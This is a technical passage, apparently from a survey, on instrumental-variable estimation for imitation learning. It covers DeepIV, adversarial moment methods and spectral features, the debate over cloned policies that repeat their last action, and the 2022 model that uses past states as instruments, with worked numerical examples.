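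The first stage should have predicted the cube of the state instead of the state. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) shows that predicting the average input X from the instrument is enough only in a linear model. In general, the learner needs the average of h(X) at each value of the instrument, for every function h it is considering.

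### The moment condition

Write the relationship as Y = h(X) + U, where h is the function to learn and U contains the confounder. If the instrument Z is valid, U averages zero at every value of Z, so

E[Y − h(X) | Z] = 0.

This is the moment condition, which requires prediction errors to average zero at every value of the instrument. In imitation, Y is the recorded action, X the current state and Z an earlier state. In the running example, when the previous state was 4, the current states average 3 and the recorded actions average −1.5. The expert's rule, −0.5 s, also predicts −1.5 on average, so its errors average zero. The cloned rule, −0.25 s, predicts −0.75 on average and so violates the condition.

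The condition is stronger than the zero covariance behind the ratio estimator because it requires the error to have zero covariance with every function of the instrument, such as its square or cube. It also relies on the disturbance being added to the output. Swamy and colleagues note that without that assumption, one can only find upper and lower bounds on h.

The true h satisfies the moment condition, but other functions may satisfy it too. Newey and Powell (2003), in *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonparametric Models*, showed that the solution is unique when the distribution of X given Z is complete, meaning that the only function of X that averages zero at every value of Z is zero itself. An instrument with just two values gives two equations, which can determine a straight line but not a curve. Completeness also fails if the past state predicts how far the craft is from the line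 but not on which side. Every rule that treats the two sides as mirror images, −0.5 s included, then averages zero at every instrument value, and the learner cannot tell one from another. Normally distributed states like those of the running example satisfy completeness. (Newey and Powell first presented the work in December 1988. A research centre reissued the hard-to-find 1989 draft as *Instrumental variables estimation for nonparametric models* in 2017.)

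### Projected error and ill-posedness

With finite data no function satisfies the condition exactly, so the learner needs a measure of how badly a candidate violates it. Projected error is the root mean square of the average prediction error at each instrument value:

projected error = √ E[ (E[Y − h(X) | Z])² ].

In the running example, the expert's rule has a projected error of 0. The clone's errors average −0.1875 z when the previous state was z, which gives a projected error of 0.375. The clone nevertheless has the lower ordinary prediction error.

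A learner can estimate projected error from the record, but the error that matters in flight is the state-by-state difference between the learned policy and the expert's. The clone's policy is off by 0.25 times the state s, a root mean square error of 0.5. Its projected error is smaller, 0.375, because it compares averages over all the states that could have followed z, and averaging removes part of the difference. Ill-posedness is the largest ratio of true policy error to projected error among the policies the learner considers. For straight lines through zero in the running example, the ratio is always 0.5 / 0.375, or 1.33.

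For curved policies it can be far larger, because averaging shrinks the curved parts of a function more than the linear part. If the state and the instrument are normally distributed with correlation r, averaging multiplies the size of some polynomial of each degree k by r^k. The table compares s(t−1), whose correlation with s(t) is 3/4, with an instrument half as strong.

| Policies considered | Ill-posedness at correlation 0.75 | Ill-posedness at correlation 0.375 |
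|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Polynomials up to degree 3 | 2.4 | 19 |
| Polynomials up to degree 10 | 18 | 18,000 |

If the learner considers every possible function, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. This makes the task an ill-posed inverse problem, in which the answer exists and may be unique, but tiny changes in the data can change it completely. For example, adding a wiggle of degree 10 with a root mean square size of 1 to the expert's policy changes the average actions at each instrument value by only about 0.06. A learner whose estimates of those averages are off by 0.06 could return either policy.

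More data reduces the sampling error but does not remove the instability, so every practical method also limits the functions it can return, which is called regularisation. Newey and Powell built h from a series of simple functions, such as polynomials, predicted each of them from the instrument, and ruled out very wiggly answers by bounding the size of the higher derivatives. This works with a few inputs, but someone has to choose the simple functions in advance, and the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of functions, as Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep IV*. Their method, DeepIV, uses neural networks to learn suitable functions from the data.

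### DeepIV: learn the distribution, then match the averages

*Deep IV* uses the effect of ticket prices on an airline's sales as its running example, with fuel cost as the instrument. Its method, DeepIV, works in two stages.

1. A first network learns the whole distribution of X given Z. For a continuous input, it takes in z and puts out the weights, means and variances of a mixture of bell curves, and training maximises the probability of the recorded inputs.
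2. A second network represents h. For each record, the learner averages h over inputs drawn from the first network's distribution at that record's z, and adjusts h to reduce the squared gap between this average and the recorded output y.

The second stage uses the individual y because the learner doesn't know the average output at z. The solution is the same either way, since the scatter of y around its average adds the same amount to the loss whatever h is. In the running example, the first network should learn a normal distribution with mean 0.75 z and variance 1.75. The second stage then looks for a rule whose average over that distribution matches the recorded actions.

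Training the second network raises a difficulty. Let θ be one of its weights, h′ the rate at which h changes with θ, and X̃ an input drawn from the learned distribution. The loss on one record is

L = (y − E[h(X̃)])²,

and its slope in θ is

dL/dθ = −2 (y − E[h(X̃)]) × E[h′(X̃)].

Computing the two averages exactly is too slow for a large network, so the learner replaces each with the value at a random draw. That gives the right slope on average only if the two draws are independent. If one draw serves in both places, the expected slope is too large by 2 Cov(h(X̃), h′(X̃)), and this is precisely the slope of the variance of h(X̃). A learner that reuses its draw is therefore minimising

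(y − E[h(X̃)])² + Var(h(X̃)),

which penalises h for varying at all among the states that could have followed z. The learned function comes out too flat.

In the running example, the second stage recovers the slope of −0.5 with two draws. With one draw, it is an ordinary regression of the recorded action on a simulated state, and its slope is too flat, at Cov(a, X̃) / Var(X̃) = −1.125 / 4 = −0.28. Cloning gives −0.25, so using one draw loses almost all the benefit of the instrument. Averaging ten shared draws in both places would cut the extra variance term to a tenth and give −0.46.

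Hartford and colleagues were aware of this. They offer the single-draw loss as an alternative that needs less computation, describe it as an upper bound on the loss they want, and say they have no guarantee that minimising it gives good answers. In their simulations it still tended to do better than the unbiased version when computing time was limited, because its gradients are less noisy. That result probably depends on how much of the input the instrument leaves unexplained. The penalty is small when z nearly determines the state, which z does not do in the running example. The 2016 preprint shows that, with the two-draw version, using one pair of draws per record and processing many records is more efficient than taking many draws for each record.

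Errors in the first stage carry over to the second. Hartford and colleagues did not analyse how, but Swamy and colleagues later proved a bound. Suppose that, for every h considered, the averages of h computed from the learned distribution have a mean squared error of at most δ, and that the second stage matches the average outputs to within a mean squared error of ε. Then the projected error is at most √δ + √ε. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance between the average output and the true average of h is at most the sum of their distances from the computed average.

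An engineer can tune each stage by its loss on held-out data. According to the preprint, this loss shows which of two candidates is better but not how far either is from the true h. The preprint also reports that the second stage favours a constant function when the instrument carries no information about the input. That result can be mistaken for evidence that the input has no effect.

### AGMM: a game over the errors

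Learning a full distribution of states is hard when the state is something like a camera image. Lewis and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments*, avoided this step by training a second network to find violations of the moment condition. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to detect them. Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models*, turned the idea into the method known as AGMM and worked out its statistical theory.

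The game follows from the moment condition in a few steps, which Swamy and colleagues set out. (The version here differs slightly in letting the slack take either sign.) First, relax the condition. Let the average error at each instrument value z equal a slack δ(z), and look for the h that makes the slack small:

minimise ½ E[δ(Z)²] subject to E[Y − h(X) | z] = δ(z) for every z.

Next, form the Lagrangian, which moves the constraints into the objective by giving each a multiplier λ(z):

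L = E[ λ(Z) (Y − h(X) − δ(Z)) + ½ δ(Z)² ].

Conditioning on Z has dropped out of this expression. Because λ depends only on Z, the average of λ(Z) times the conditional error is the same as the average of λ(Z) times the individual errors. Setting the slope in δ(z) to zero gives δ(z) = λ(z), and substituting that leaves

L = E[ λ(Z) (Y − h(X)) − ½ λ(Z)² ].

Finally, write the multipliers as a function f(Z) and double everything. The result is the AGMM game:

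min over h, max over f of E[ 2(Y − h(X)) f(Z) − f(Z)² ].

The modeller chooses h, and the adversary chooses f, which can depend only on the instrument. Let r(z) be the modeller's average error at z. The payoff at z is 2rf − f² = r² − (f − r)², so the adversary does best by setting f(z) = r(z), in effect regressing the modeller's errors on the instrument. The modeller therefore minimises the average of r², the square of the projected error. Each record enters the payoff once, with its own x, y and z, so the learner needs neither a model of X given Z nor two draws of X for the same z.

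In the running example, let the policy be −b s and the adversary's function be c z. The payoff is then 6c(b − 0.5) − 4c². Against the clone, which has b = 0.25, the adversary's best choice is c = −0.1875, which gives a payoff of 0.375², or about 0.14. Because c is negative, the modeller lowers the payoff by raising b towards 0.5. At b = 0.5, the payoff is −4c², so the adversary's best choice is c = 0.

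How the players get there depends on the training. If both take small gradient steps at the same time, b overshoots 0.5 because c is still negative when b reaches it, then c changes sign and pulls b back. The term −4c² damps these swings, but b and c still spiral outwards if the step size exceeds about 0.22. Without the term, they would do so at any step size. Neural networks make the game harder because the payoff is no longer a simple function of the weights. Dikkala and colleagues describe their training procedures for that case as heuristics.

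Training only has to reach an approximate equilibrium, a pair of functions where neither player could improve the payoff by more than ε/2 by switching. The adversary's best payoff against the current h is the squared projected error, so the current payoff is at least that minus ε/2. If the modeller switched to the true function, the errors would average zero at every z and the payoff would be −E[f(Z)²], which is at most zero, so the current payoff is at most ε/2. The squared projected error is therefore at most ε, and the projected error at most √ε.

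The argument holds only if the modeller's class of functions contains the true h and the adversary's class contains every possible pattern of average errors. The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose the learned policy contains an unwanted term s² − 4. Its average given the previous state is 0.5625 (z² − 4), which is uncorrelated with z, so an adversary restricted to straight lines would miss it.

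Dikkala and colleagues also bound the error due to limited data. If both classes are rich enough and the payoff includes the penalty on f², the projected error shrinks at a rate set by the classes' critical radius, a measure of how closely their functions can fit pure noise in a sample of a given size. This rate is the best possible for many classes. Multiplying the bound on the projected error by the ill-posedness gives a bound on the error of h itself.

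### Related methods and the tests of 2020

Kernel IV (Singh and colleagues, 2019) keeps the two regressions of two-stage least squares but uses infinitely many simple functions, defined implicitly by a kernel, which measures similarity between data points. It has an exact solution, so training cannot fail, but its accuracy depends on a kernel chosen beforehand. DeepGMM (Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel, 2019) is, like AGMM, a game between two networks, but its penalty on the adversary is more elaborate and reweighted. Dikkala and colleagues argue that the reweighting is unnecessary if the aim is a small projected error. Deep feature IV (DFIV, 2020) is a two-stage method in which networks learn the features for both regressions.

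In the simulations of Dikkala and colleagues, the best method depended on the problem. With 2,000 records, ten inputs and ten instruments, two-stage least squares with cubic polynomials had mean squared errors mostly in the thousands. When the true function was an absolute value, a version of the game that uses random forests had an error of 0.05, and AGMM had 0.06. With one input, one instrument and 300 records, two-stage least squares still did best when the true function was a cubic polynomial, with an error of 0.004 against 0.22 for a kernel version of the game. AGMM had lower average errors than DeepGMM on all three image tasks, but with ten runs each the margins of error overlap.

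### Accuracy and stability: results from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has made it clearer when these estimators fail. Meunier, Moulin and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Spectral Feature Learning for Instrumental Variable Regression*, study a method that first learns which functions of the input the instrument predicts best. These are called spectral features, and each has a singular value, the factor by which averaging shrinks it. In the running example they are the polynomials behind the table above, with singular values 1, 0.75, 0.56 and so on. If the learner uses the best d features and n records, its error is of the order of

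(the part of h outside the d features) + √(d / n) / σ,

where σ is the smallest singular value in use. Taken at face value for the running example, going from cubic polynomials to degree 10 multiplies the data needed for the same second term by about 150.

Meunier and colleagues distinguish three cases, which they call good, bad and ugly. In the good case, the leading features capture h and the singular values fall slowly. In the bad case, the singular values fall fast, and the learner needs much more data. In the ugly case, h lies mostly outside the leading features, and the method fails however strong the instrument is. Their simulations, which controlled both properties, broadly supported this. The expert's rule in the running example is a good case, because a straight line is the first feature after the constant.

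They also show that, once the features are fixed, the game and two-stage least squares have the same solution. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how they learn the features and how reliably training converges.

The spectral method fails in the ugly case because it picks its features without using the output. Meunier, Wornbard and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Aware Spectral Feature Learning for Instrumental Variable Regression*, add a term to the training loss that rewards features of the instrument for predicting the output. They also found that a standard benchmark had favored the original method, because its true function happens to line up with the leading features. That benchmark uses small images of hearts, with the vertical position as the hidden confounder. On a harder version, where the function approximates the orientation of an ellipse, the original method did much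 worse than DFIV, while the new one matched or slightly beat DFIV.

The same paper also tests the methods on a problem closer to imitation, estimating from recorded transitions how well a given policy would do. No method was best throughout. DFIV's estimates were poor for balancing a pole on a cart and good for driving an underpowered car up a hill, while the new method's were the reverse. Its error bound holds only if training finds good features, and Meunier and colleagues leave open whether training a neural network on their loss will do so.

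The best regularisation strength depends on how well h aligns with what the instrument predicts, which nobody knows in advance. In *Adaptive Estimation and Inference in Conditional Moment Models via the Discrepancy Principle*, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) choose it from the losses observed in the data and an assumed bound on the statistical error. For regularised versions of both DeepIV and the adversarial game, their rule achieves the same error rates as if the alignment were known, up to a limit beyond which it needs repeated rounds of fitting. The guarantee assumes that the function classes are rich enough and that the fitting succeeds.

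*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) still uses the penalised game. Its objective is E[h f] − λ E[f²], where h now stands for the prediction error. With λ = ½, this is half the AGMM payoff. The paper also analyses how fast the game's solution converges.

Statistical theory of this kind mostly assumes that training succeeds, and the evidence for that assumption is weaker. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao's thesis, tests DFIV and DeepGMM as estimators for imitation with hidden confounders. Shao conjectures that their results are due to unstable training, which in DeepGMM's case resembles the well-known instability of generative adversarial networks.

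## Why copied policies repeat their last action: the dispute of 2006 to 2021

Before anyone applied these estimators to imitation, researchers disagreed about whether imitation had a confounding problem. The dispute concerned latching, a fault that engineers kept seeing in cloned policies. The policy repeats its last action when it should take a different one, so a car that has begun to turn keeps turning, or a car that has stopped stays stopped.

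In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2006), LeCun, Muller and colleagues predicted this fault for a 50-centimetre truck that learned to steer from camera images. Several successive frames would have helped the network detect nearby obstacles, but would also have let it infer the current rate of turn. Because people steer smoothly, that rate is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle. The researchers expected that the network would just continue the current turn and that the robot "would simply turn in circles". They therefore gave the network only the current frame, and they report no test of their prediction.

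In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla and colleagues measured the braking version in a simulated city. In their recordings a stopped car nearly always stays stopped a moment later, so the network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. They trained networks on 2 to 100 hours of driving and measured the share of trips that failed because the car stood still for at least the last 8 seconds. This share rose with the amount of data. On empty streets in an unfamiliar town and weather, 4 per cent of trips ran out of time for networks trained on 10 hours of driving, and 42 per cent for those trained on 100 hours. In the town and weather used for training, the figures were about 1 and 2 per cent. Networks that differed only in their random seed differed widely in how often they stopped, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

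### Causal confusion

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, proposed that the learner mistakes a by-product of the expert's actions for their cause. In their example, two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but the dashboard is masked in the second network's images. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. The light predicts the recorded braking well, but on the road it stays off until the car brakes. The second network has to rely on cues such as pedestrians, and it drives better despite having less information.

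Their experiments recreated this situation in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (the underpowered car on a hill), a one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games. They compared two learners with the same network design and demonstrations. Only one learner's input included the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a symbol on the screen. Both learners predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The learner without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the demonstrations increased, while the other needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the learner with the previous action played worse than the other even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

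Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs the expert uses. In MountainCar, the previous state and action determine the current state, so a learner that knows both gains no further information about the expert's action from the current state, even if the expert relies on that state.

A version of the running example without any disturbance has a similar problem. Starting 8 units off the line, the expert moves by −4, −2 and −1. Each action cancels half the current distance, and each action after the first is also half the previous one. A learner that sees both the distance and the previous action cannot tell the rule "cancel half the distance" from the rule "repeat half the last action". The second rule fails when something new happens. If a knock pushes the craft from 2 to 5 just after a move of −2, the second rule moves it by −1, −0.5 and so on, and it ends up 3 units off the line. If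 the craft starts from rest, the second rule never moves it at all.

De Haan and colleagues therefore let the learner experiment. They train a single network with random subsets of the inputs masked, so that it learns a policy for every subset. The learner then either tries out different subsets and keeps the one that gets the most reward, or asks the expert about states where the policies disagree. Trying out policies identified the right inputs for MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also worked on those two tasks but failed on the Atari games. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) later used the engineer's ability to set the starting state to decide which inputs to mask, without using rewards or asking an expert questions.

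### Copycat policies

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) traced many such failures to the policy's reliance on the previous action. They expect these failures when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can recover past actions from its inputs. For example, when a driver waits at a red light and starts moving once it turns green, a policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every action correctly except the start, but it would never drive off if it controlled the car.

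To detect copying, they trained a separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. They cloned experts on six simulated robots, hiding the velocities from the learner and giving it the last two observations instead. On every robot, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of that for the expert. Some clones trained to control a running robot never started to move.

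Their remedy adds an adversary, a network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy is trained to prevent this. The adversary also receives the expert's current action, so training does not push the policy to discard information that helps predict that action. Combined with a limit on how much information the features carry, the adversary raised the reward on a two-legged walker from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. On Hopper, the adversary alone more than doubled the reward but made the error on held-out expert actions ten times larger, so low prediction error was a poor guide to good control there, as in the running example. The method did not significantly improve results with camera images.

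### The reply: nothing is hidden

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) agreed that copied policies repeat their last action but denied that confounding was the cause. De Haan and colleagues had called the previous state and action a confounder, but the recordings contain both. If the learner sees everything the expert used, E[a|s] equals E[a|do(s)], so there is no confounding.

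Spencer and colleagues blame covariate shift instead. The learner relies on an input that predicts the expert's actions well, such as the last action, and when it runs on its own, its mistakes feed back into that input. One wrong decision to brake then leads to another. If a clone errs on a fraction ε of the recorded steps, its extra loss over a run of T steps can reach T²ε, because one error can lead to unfamiliar states for the rest of the run. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, the bound is 100, enough for every step to go wrong. If the error rate is ε in the states the learner itself visits, the bound is uTε, where u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1 and the same error rate and number of steps, this bound is 1.

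They argue that more data eliminates latching if the learner's model can represent the expert's policy and the data cover enough situations. If the model is too limited, they propose running the learner in a simulator to find which states it visits, then giving more weight to the recordings of those states. The expert must have visited them at least occasionally. They prove guarantees for the method but could not show a benefit on the standard benchmarks, because plain cloning already did nearly as well as the expert on most of them.

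They also gave cloned policies the previous action. This did no harm on MountainCar, where the average reward was −105, compared with −108 without it. The reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451 on the two-legged walker and from 3,353 to 2,919 on a four-legged robot, but both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. These results suggest that better training removes much of the harm, though perhaps not all of it.

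The reply is convincing for the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, where the learner's input included everything the expert used. It fits some other cases less well. Wen and colleagues' experts saw velocities that the learner did not, and Codevilla and colleagues' expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. Spencer and colleagues also concede that a confounder missing from the data would cause poor performance no matter how much data there was.

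### An unrecorded disturbance

Swamy and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the reply, studied the case conceded there. They agree that de Haan and colleagues' examples contain no confounding, but they propose persistent noise in the expert's actions as a plausible explanation for latching.

The running example confirms that such noise can cause it. Suppose the learner sees the previous action as well as the state. With unlimited data, regression gives

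a(t) ≈ −0.36 s(t) + 0.43 a(t−1),

although the expert ignores the previous action. That action contains the draw u(t−1), which is also part of the current disturbance, so it helps to predict what the craft will do next. The table shows what happens when each policy runs under the original disturbance.

| Policy | Mean squared error on recorded actions | Variance of the state | Correlation of successive actions |
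|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rule | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Clone that sees the state | 1.75 | 8 | 0.38 |
| Clone that also sees the previous action | 1.43 | 9.8 | 0.54 |

The extra input improves prediction, worsens control and makes the policy more repetitive, which is the pattern that de Haan and colleagues reported.

Persistent noise probably did not cause the best-known cases, though. Codevilla and colleagues sometimes pushed the steering off course, but they left the push out of the actions the network learned to copy. LeCun and colleagues recorded the operator's steering commands, which a bump in the ground would not alter directly. Swamy's own explanation of driving in circles, from December 2022, is that the expert sees information the learner lacks, and that the learner trains on the expert's past actions but has to act on its own. Persistent noise is a possible cause of latching, but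 these cases are not evidence that it is a common one.

### What more data and an instrument can do

The explanations imply different results from larger datasets. If covariate shift is the cause, a flexible enough model should learn to ignore the last action once the data contain enough cases where the right action differs from it. In the running example with a fresh disturbance at every step, regression on both inputs gives the correct weights, −0.5 on the state and 0 on the previous action. With the persistent disturbance, the weight on the previous action stays at 0.43 no matter how long the recording is. If causal confusion is the cause, more data may or may not help. More demonstrations helped in some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, but they cannot help in the disturbance-free example, because both rules fit every recording that starts from the expert's own course.

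Codevilla and colleagues found that failures rise with more data, which does not follow directly from any of the three. They attribute this to a lack of variety, because all the recordings came from one town and extra hours mostly added examples of the most common behaviour.

An instrument helps only against the unrecorded disturbance. In the running example, using s(t−1) and s(t−2) as instruments for the state and the previous action gives the correct weights of −0.5 and 0. In the disturbance-free example, "cancel half the distance" and "repeat half the last action" both predict the recorded actions exactly, so their errors average zero at every value of any instrument and the moment condition does not distinguish them. When the disturbance is independent from step to step, cloning is already right on average, and an instrument only makes the estimate less precise. An instrument also cannot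 supply the expert's actions in states that the recordings do not cover.

### Asking the expert

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) addresses both the confounding and the missing states. It repeats the standard remedy for covariate shift, running the learned policy, asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and retraining on all the answers collected so far. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the method. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell wrote the paper and tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

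The expert's answers avoid the confounding because the expert names an intended action, which the wind cannot alter. Averaging such answers gives E[a|do(s)], as Swamy and colleagues point out. This works only if the learner receives the intended action. If the pilot answers by flying the craft and the logger stores its heading, the data again include the wind's effect.

The drawback is the number of questions the expert must answer. De Haan and colleagues found that when the previous action was among the inputs, DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to do about as well as a clone without that input. In Wen and colleagues' tests on the two-legged walker, 100 queries gave a reward of 701 and 1,000 gave 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. On a simulated humanoid, 500,000 queries gave only 812, against 4,963 for the expert. Only a program could answer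 that many questions. Spencer and colleagues add that a person has to respond quickly without controlling the machine, which is hard to do well. A learner driving a car may also have to enter dangerous situations before it can ask about them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory supports part of the covariate-shift account. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a proof by Foster and colleagues that cloning with a suitable loss need not get worse as tasks get longer, provided the expert is free of noise and the learner's model can represent the expert's policy. They then study an expert whose actions are sometimes replaced by random ones. If the learner has only recordings, the number it needs to match the noise-free expert can grow exponentially with the length of the task. When each action has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced,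 only about one 50-step recording in 200 has no replaced actions. If the learner can query the noisy expert, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially. These results do not directly apply to robots in persistent wind, because the noise is drawn independently at each step and the method was tested on language models solving arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

There is little direct evidence about latching in current robot policies. Park and Levine hypothesize that human demonstrations are strongly correlated over time. If they are right, the first of Wen and colleagues' two conditions is met. The second depends on whether a policy can recover past actions from its inputs. Researchers could detect latching by comparing how predictable a robot's actions are with how predictable its demonstrators' were, but this would not identify the cause, because either feedback or persistent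 noise can make a clone more repetitive.

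## Past states as instruments: the 2022 model and its guarantee

The proposal to use past states as instruments in imitation learning dates from a workshop paper, *What Would the Expert do(·)?* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021). The paper treated two kinds of hidden confounding together: persistent disturbances to the expert's actions, and the expert's reactions to part of the state that the learner cannot see. The full paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2022, covers only the disturbances.

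A separate paper covers the case where the expert knows something the learner doesn't, and it uses a different remedy. Swamy's example is a driver who sees a stop sign that the learner's sensors miss. The learner may still work out that it should stop by watching other cars slow down over several steps. A past state is not a valid instrument in this case, because the hidden circumstance stays the same throughout and has already affected the past states.

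### The model and its three conditions

The 2022 model consists of two equations. F stands for the dynamics, the rule that turns one state and action into the next state:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), a(t−1))

a(t) = π_E(s(t)) + u(t) + u(t−1).

The draws u are independent of each other and have mean zero. The running example is the case F(s, a) = s + a. In the general model too, u(t−1) enters both a(t) and, through the previous action, s(t), which makes it the confounder. The model does not restrict the form of F or π_E, so the argument for the instrument also covers nonlinear systems.

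Swamy and colleagues check the previous state, s(t−1), against the three conditions. As in the running example, it meets independence because it contains no draw later than u(t−2), and it meets exclusion because the expert's rule uses only the current state.

For relevance, the 2022 guarantee assumes that the previous state affects the current one, but the method only needs the two to be correlated. If an expert cancels the whole distance at every step, then s(t) = u(t−1) + u(t−2). Here s(t−1) has no effect on s(t), but the two still have a correlation of 0.5 because both contain u(t−2). The ratio estimator gives −1 / 1 = −1, which is this expert's rule. The shared draw doesn't bias the estimate because it is absent from the noise in the action at time t.

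Swamy remarks that econometrics papers often argue at length for an instrument, whereas here "the arrow of time gives us an instrument for free". The order of time does guarantee that later gusts cannot affect earlier states, but independence also depends on the assumption that the wind's noise horizon is two steps.

### Why the noise has to be additive

The model also assumes that a gust shifts the action by the same amount in every state. Without some such restriction, even a valid instrument usually yields only a range of possible answers. Balke and Pearl (2013) show this in *Counterfactual Probabilities* for clinical trials in which some patients refuse their assigned treatment. The random assignment is the instrument, and a patient's unrecorded character may affect both refusal and recovery.

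Suppose half of the patients assigned to treatment take it, and 80 per cent of them recover, while 40 per cent of those who refuse recover. In the control group, where nobody can get the treatment, 45 per cent recover. Because assignment was random, half of the control group would also have refused, and 40 per cent of that half recover. The other half must therefore recover at a rate of 50 per cent, so the treatment raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points for patients willing to take it.

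Nobody observed the refusers under treatment. Their recovery rate with it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the average effect over all patients is between −5 and +45 points. If the treatment raises everyone's chance of recovery by the same amount, the average effect is 30 points, the figure the ratio estimator gives. *Deriving Bounds and Inequality Constraints Using Logical Relations Among Counterfactuals* (2020) obtains such ranges by different reasoning.

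Additive noise does the same job in imitation. Suppose instead that the gust also changes how sharply the craft responds, so that

a(t) = −(0.5 + 0.1 u(t−1)) s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1).

Placing the craft at s makes u(t−1) average zero, so the interventional policy is still −0.5 s. But in the recordings, u(t−1) and s(t) vary together, and their product averages 1 at every value of s(t−1), so the rule that satisfies the moment condition is −0.5 s − 0.1. A learner that follows this rule pushes the craft steadily to one side, even though the instrument is independent of every relevant gust.

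Kaddour and colleagues note that additivity makes the model more restrictive than a related causal approach to imitation. Additivity also fits the 2022 paper's intensive care example badly, because the recorded action there is whether the patient received treatment. A disturbance can only cancel a treatment the doctor intended or add one the doctor did not intend, so the noise depends on the intention, which the model rules out.

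In return, the assumption lets a learner recover the expert's policy in cases that fail the general graphical conditions for imitation, such as the conditions in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022).

### From projected error to lost reward

Theorem 5.1 of the 2022 paper limits how much reward a given projected error can cost. Let each step bring a reward between −1 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total over T steps when policy π flies in the original wind. If the projected error of π is at most ε, then

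J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ c κ ε T².

Here κ is the ill-posedness and c describes how well the noise hides small differences between actions. The proof has four steps.

1. By the definition of κ, the root mean square difference between the learned and the expert's intended actions, over the states the expert visited, is at most κε.
2. A small difference in action can matter a lot, for instance if one heading clears a branch and the other hits it. The noise blurs this. Swamy and colleagues assume that shifting the action by δ changes the probability of any outcome of the noisy action by at most cδ. For a normal draw with variance 1, c = 1/2 is enough. Averaged over the expert's states, the change in probability is then at most cκε.
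3. The performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, turns differences at single steps into a difference in total reward. Let Q(s, a) be the reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the learner's policy afterwards. The gap J(π_E) − J(π) equals the sum, over the steps of the expert's flight, of the average of Q for the expert's action minus Q for the learner's.
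4. At step t there are T − t + 1 rewards left, and a different action can change each by at most 2. If the errors are spread evenly over the flight, adding up the steps gives T(T + 1) cκε, or roughly T² cκε. (If they all came at the start, the factor could approach 2T².)

The bound refers only to states the expert visited, so it needs no data from other states. Its drawback is the T² factor, which arises because the proof allows for one wrong action to ruin the rest of the flight.

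For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the constant c is 1/(2σ), so the guarantee gets worse as the wind gets weaker, and there is no guarantee in still air. This is because the theorem allows the reward to jump at any action and only the noise smooths those jumps, not because calm weather is dangerous. If the reward changed gradually with the action, the guarantee would depend less on the noise.

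### How strong the past state is

In the running example, successive states have a correlation of 3/4, and κ is its reciprocal, 4/3. The projected error of a linear rule depends on the average state given the previous one, and the standard deviation of that average is only 3/4 that of the state.

The same calculation for an expert who cancels a fraction k of the distance gives a correlation of 1 − k/2, so that

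κ = 2 / (2 − k).

An expert who corrects a tenth of the distance has κ = 1.05, one who corrects all of it has κ = 2, and one who overcorrects by half has κ = 4. Past states are therefore strong instruments for an expert who corrects gently, and they weaken as the corrections get larger.

For linear policies with several state variables, Swamy and colleagues bound κ by the square root of a ratio. The numerator is the variance of the state in its most variable direction, and the denominator is the variance of the predicted state in its least variable direction. In the running example this gives √(4 / 2.25) = 4/3, which equals κ. With more variables the bound can be far too high. If position has a variance of 4 and speed a variance of 0.04, the bound is at least 10 even when the instrument predicts both perfectly, and changing the units would change it. Their computation for longer-lasting noise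 predicts the state from the dynamics alone. In the running example that would give a prediction of 0.5 s(t−1) and a κ of 2, because it leaves out the draw that successive states share.

κ can be read as a measure of instrument strength only if the instrument is valid. The paper explains κ with the extreme case in which the instrument is the current state itself, and says κ would then equal 1. But the current state contains the confounder, so it isn't a valid instrument. With s(t) as the instrument, the clone has zero projected error and a policy error of 0.5, so the ratio is infinite.

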